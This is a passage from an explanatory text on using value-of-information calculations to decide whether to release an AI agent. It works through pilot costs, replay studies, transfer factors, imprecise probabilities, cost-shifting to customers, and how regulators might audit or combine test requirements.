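An evaluator can turn these ideas into five steps.

1. Name the decision and work out the failure rate at which the best action changes.
2. Run a small pilot in conditions as close to real use as is safe.
3. List the assumptions that could reverse the decision, and check the likeliest first.
4. Estimate the value and cost of each available study, buy the one that gains most per dollar, then update the estimates and repeat.
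5. Stop when no study, or combination of studies, is worth more than it costs.

In the original release decision, the break-even point is 150 failures per million tasks. Suppose the company pilots the agent on 1,000 real requests, with a person checking every action before it takes effect. At $10 a request, the pilot costs $10,000. A plan to release the agent only if the pilot shows no failures is worth about $591,000, whereas 1,000 ordinary test tasks were worth nothing. The difference comes from the possibility that the agent fails 2,000 times per million tasks, which accounts for most of the expected loss. At that rate, the pilot has an 86% chance of showing at least one failure.

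There is an 89% chance that the pilot will be clean. If it is, the company should now release the agent unless a further study gives it reason not to. The company then considers a $100,000 replay study that is right 90% of the time. After the clean pilot, this study is worth about $158,000, so the company buys it. The table shows the most that further information could be worth at each stage if both studies give reassuring results.

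| Stage | Best action | Value of learning the failure rate in tests | Value of learning the transfer factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any study | Hold back | $664,000 | $854,000 |
| After a clean pilot | Release | $98,000 | $281,000 |
| After the replay study also points to a factor of 1 | Release | $0 | $39,000 |

At the last stage, the company should release the agent unless it can find a study of the transfer factor that costs less than $39,000. If the replay study had indicated a factor of 20, the company should have withheld the agent.

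A pilot like this isn't always possible. If a single failure could be catastrophic and a person might not catch it in time, the evaluator has to use simulated conditions and accept more doubt about the transfer factor.

In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) proposes a similar funding rule for companies adopting AI. The EVPI sets a ceiling on spending, the EVSI measures the expected value of the information from a particular pilot, and a pilot worth less than its cost needs some other stated justification. An invented refund system shows why a good pilot may not justify full release. In the example, 1% of actions are unsafe, each unsafe action that gets through costs $200, and the company will accept losses of $300,000 a year. At 300 actions a day, the expected annual loss is $219,000 even without review. The company's reviewers can check 600 actions a day and catch 85%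 of the unsafe ones they check. At 1,644 actions a day, they can check little more than a third, and the expected annual loss is about $828,000. A pilot at the lower volume would reveal the error rate but not that reviewers would be overwhelmed at the higher volume.

### Objections to the calculation

Nobody can be sure that the chance of a transfer factor of 20 is 30%. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, suggests that analysts who can't defend one set of probabilities should calculate the value of information for every set that fits the evidence, then report the range. If the chance of a factor of 20 could be anywhere from 10% to 50%, learning the factor in the original decision is worth between $410,000 and $940,000, so a $100,000 study that could settle the question would be worth buying throughout the range. The value is highest at about 23%, where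 the company is indifferent between releasing and holding back. Iskandar proves that the maximum value of perfect information can lie inside the range, so an analyst who checks only the extremes may miss it.

A cautious company might instead judge each action by its worst average result over the range. It would hold back at first and value learning the factor at $610,000. Iskandar shows that in some problems this rule gives a value above the whole range from the ordinary calculation. A company should therefore choose its decision rule before it sees the results.

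In this example, testing can't become more valuable than modelling through a change in the disputed probabilities alone, because knowing the transfer factor is always enough to make the decision. But it can if the factor's possible values change. If the worse factor is 10 instead of 20, the company should release the agent without further study, and testing is worth up to $440,000, compared with up to $390,000 for modelling. Analysts who disagree about priors should therefore first ask how large the transfer factor could plausibly be.

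The calculation also assigns no value to searching for unlisted scenarios, because it leaves out their losses. In the changed decision, release gains $136,000 on average, so an unlisted failure costing $50 million would wipe out that gain if its probability were more than about 0.27%. The company can't tell from the calculation whether the real probability is lower, so it needs to use judgement to set aside money for a scenario search.

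The value of information also depends on who bears the losses. Suppose the company pays only $2,000 of each $10,000 loss in the original decision, and its customers bear the rest. Release would then earn the company $1.12 million on average, although the company and its customers together would still lose $376,000. Learning either the failure rate or the transfer factor alone wouldn't change the company's decision, so each is worth nothing to the company by itself. Learning both would be worth $150,000, because the company would then avoid the worst row. A company that considered one study at a time would buy neither. Regulators could correct this by making the company pay for all the harm, or by requiring studies whose value to the public exceeds their cost.

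Regulators may still prefer a fixed list of tests, because they can easily check whether a company has run them and compare its results with other companies' results. A value-of-information calculation is easier to manipulate. In the original decision, a company that wanted to avoid a $100,000 study of the transfer factor could claim that the chance of a factor of 20 was 2% instead of 30%. Learning the factor would then appear to be worth only $82,000.

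A company could reduce this problem by publishing its probabilities and costs before it chooses its studies, so that outsiders can redo the calculation. Regulators could also combine a short list of compulsory tests with a budget that the company allocates by value of information. Srivastava's framework similarly includes some risk checks that no projected gain can override. The compulsory tests would still need to suit the decision. In the original release decision, a rule requiring 1,000 ordinary test tasks would be easy to audit, but their results could not change what the company should do.
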